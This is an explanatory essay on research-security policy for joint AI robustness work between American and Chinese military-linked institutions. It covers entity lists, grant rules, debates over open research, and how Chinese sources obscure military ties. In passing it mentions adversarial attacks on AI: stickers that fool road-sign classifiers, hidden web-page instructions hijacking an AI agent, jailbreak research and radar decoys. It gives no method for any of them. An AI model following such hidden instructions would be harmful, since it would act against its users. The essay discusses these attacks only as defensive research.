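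The first case study in *Fox in the Henhouse* involves two universities with AI security groups. According to Texas Scorecard's *UT Researchers Worked With Chinese Military-Linked Academics*, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Arizona State University wrote a 2025 paper with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang. The committee said the research, on high-stakes decisions in uncertain environments, could be applied to electronic warfare and cyber defense. Decision-making under uncertainty is relevant to autonomous systems but is a much wider subject than defending a model against attack.

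### Lists, reviews and grant rules

American policy still treats research as open by default. In 1985 President Reagan directed that fundamental research, the kind scientists normally publish, stay unrestricted as far as possible (National Security Decision Directive 189). In January 2021, National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 set stricter rules for protecting federally funded research from foreign interference.

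The Pentagon also keeps a list of foreign institutions that it associates with problematic activity, as section 1286 of the 2019 defense authorization law requires. It expanded the list in 2026, and on August 17 it ordered 30 American institutions to review their ties. A review can lead a university to end a partnership but does not itself ban one.

Other governments have taken similar steps. What matters for AI security is whether a rule would stop an American, Canadian or Australian professor from writing a paper on adversarial examples with someone at a Chinese defense-linked university:

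| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on such a paper |
|---|---|---|
| US Entity List | Exports of goods and technology to listed organizations | Usually none if the work is fundamental research |
| Section 1286 list | Pentagon research grants, through risk reviews | Could count against an American applicant |
| SAFE Research Act, a bill in Congress | US science funding for people and institutions that work with certain foreign entities | Could cost the American author federal funding |
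| Canada's 2024 *Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* | Federal grants in sensitive fields if a participating researcher has ties to a listed institution | Blocks the grant if the Chinese partner takes part in the funded project |
| Australia's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024* | Transfers of controlled military and dual-use technology to foreigners | Usually none, because the law exempts fundamental research |

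The European Union has relied more on advice. Its non-binding *Council Recommendation on Enhancing Research Security*, adopted in May 2024, urges member states to assess the risks of foreign partnerships. It does not single out China.

After *Fox in the Henhouse*, the Pentagon adopted several of the House Select Committee on China's proposals in a memo dated December 9. According to the committee's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*, the memo bars fundamental research awards to companies on a separate list of Chinese military companies. That rule does not cover joint papers with universities. The memo's calls for a shared database of risk reviews and, where practicable, automated checks on researchers' ties could matter more.

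In February 2026, Stoff and colleagues urged Congress to go much further by passing the SAFE Research Act and creating one federal center to vet grants for every agency. They noted that six of the 11 universities in an NSF-funded research security center had each published at least ten papers with the 45 laboratories. They see this as a failure of the NSF's approach to risk. But large research universities publish a great deal with many partners, so the number of papers alone doesn't show that the universities ignored warnings.

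### The argument over open research

Supporters of tighter rules argue that early, openly published research can still end up in weapons. The House Select Committee on the CCP writes in *From Ph.D. to PLA* that calling research "fundamental" "does not make it harmless". The committee claims that Pentagon-funded fundamental research has helped PLA programs in hypersonics, explosives and AI. Its chairman, Moolenaar, cites Pentagon-funded stealth research at Duke University that reportedly contributed to China's J-20 fighter.

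Supporters also argue that the exchange is unequal. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the committee regards Chinese research institutions as "deeply politicized" and subordinate to national goals, including military ones. An American professor may see a joint paper as basic science while the Chinese partner's laboratory has orders to look for military uses.

The Chinese embassy has accused American politicians of stretching national security to block normal scientific exchange, The Washington Times reported. The embassy has an obvious interest in saying so, but there is independent evidence that suspicion does harm. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Some 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The survey followed a wave of prosecutions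 under the Justice Department's China Initiative, so it doesn't measure the effect of the newer lists.

Broad lists could also hinder AI safety research, because some universities do both safety and military-linked work. Concordia AI's list of key safety groups includes an AI security laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and *Fox in the Henhouse* identifies the university as a military-linked partner. An American working with that laboratory on jailbreaks could lose a grant because of research in another department. But none of the investigations described here identifies a joint AI safety project that ended because of a list or review.

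A list of designated defense laboratories would reduce this risk, but it would miss military work at other laboratories, and a professor could evade it by giving a different affiliation on the paper. Reviewing each project would be more accurate than either kind of list, but it requires people who can read Chinese sources and understand the research.

### Is robustness research a special case?

A shared defense can benefit both China and the United States when it protects civilian systems. If Chinese and American researchers find a way to prevent a sticker from making a car misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign, drivers in both countries are safer and neither army gains much. The same is true of a method that prevents hidden instructions on a web page from hijacking an AI agent.

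Military target recognition is different. If both armies trained their classifiers on fake radar reflectors, as NUDT did in simulation, each would recognize more of the other's decoys, and its own decoys would protect it less. The army that relied more on deception would be worse off. American officials want to be able to fool Chinese AI, so they have a reason not to help make it robust.

Other governments may still want China's military AI to be robust enough not to start a war by mistake. A radar system that confuses a civilian truck with a missile launcher is dangerous to both sides. Researchers could share ways of testing for false alarms without sharing the model, the sensor's settings or data from real weapons, but anyone who runs a good test also learns where a system is weak.

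Sharing an attack is riskier because someone could use it before developers have trained against it, but keeping it secret prevents other developers from training against it at all. When the target is a civilian product, researchers can reduce the risk by telling its maker before they publish. They can't do this when the target is an opponent's weapon without warning the opponent.

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) distinguish between research areas by asking whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They see promise in shared protocols and in ways to verify claims about AI systems. By the same tests, joint work on a benchmark for chatbots would be easier to defend than joint work on radar recognition, even if both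 projects were about robustness.

Restrictions on joint papers also don't stop PLA scientists from using published methods, datasets and models, which account for much of what the PLA gains from American research. NUDT needed no American co-author to use the MSTAR radar images or Meta's Llama. A ban on collaboration would block benefits that aren't available by download, such as advice about failed experiments, training for students and access to unpublished data.

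### How scrutiny changes what China publishes

Outside attention gives Chinese institutions a reason to remove the details that outsiders depend on. One example is the powder metallurgy laboratory at Central South University, which had the most joint papers with Americans in the study by Stoff and colleagues. In 2019 its website described service to "national defense construction" and materials for "strategic weapons". The current version uses the phrases "major national strategies" and "key strategies" instead. Its pages on the laboratory's structure and academic committee appeared blank to readers in North America. Stoff and colleagues say the site may be awaiting an update, but they consider deliberate concealment more likely.

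Papers and company documents can obscure ties as well:

- Most English-language papers from the nuclear weapons complex's mathematics institute omit its parent organization, CAEP.
- Two papers from Harbin Institute of Technology credit a laboratory "of BICE", without explaining that this is the Beijing Institute of Control Engineering, a spacecraft developer that the US blacklisted in 2022.
- iFlytek's 2018 annual report mentioned "strategic cooperation" with Princeton. The report then disappeared from the company's website, according to a 2019 Reuters article cited by Stoff and colleagues. Princeton confirmed a gift but denied that there was a cooperation agreement.

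Foreign scrutiny is only one explanation. An abbreviation may be a habit, and scientists' CVs replace the names of military programs with "XX" because the work is secret within China. The concealment is also uneven, as the mathematics institute's website still lists the 1992 founding of its "National Defense" laboratory.

There is better evidence that foreign studies have reduced access to Chinese sources in general. In 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, cut off many foreign users from some of its collections, so researchers on military AI lost some access. The Wall Street Journal reported that May that American think-tank studies based on open Chinese sources, including work by CSET, had helped prompt Beijing's restrictions on data.

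This makes any fall in the counts hard to interpret. Strider found more than 3,500 joint papers with PLA-affiliated institutions in 2019 and nearly 2,500 in 2024. The decline could mean that American scientists were collaborating less with these institutions, or that fewer of the military affiliations were recognizable. If the true number had stayed at 4,000 and the share with a recognizable military affiliation had fallen from 88% to 62%, the counts would be almost the same. A government that judged its restrictions by published papers could therefore conclude that they had worked when the affiliations were only better hidden.

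Investigators can partly protect themselves by saving Chinese pages when they first find them and recording every version of a laboratory's name. Stoff and colleagues could document that the powder metallurgy laboratory had changed its wording only because an archived copy of the 2019 page survived.
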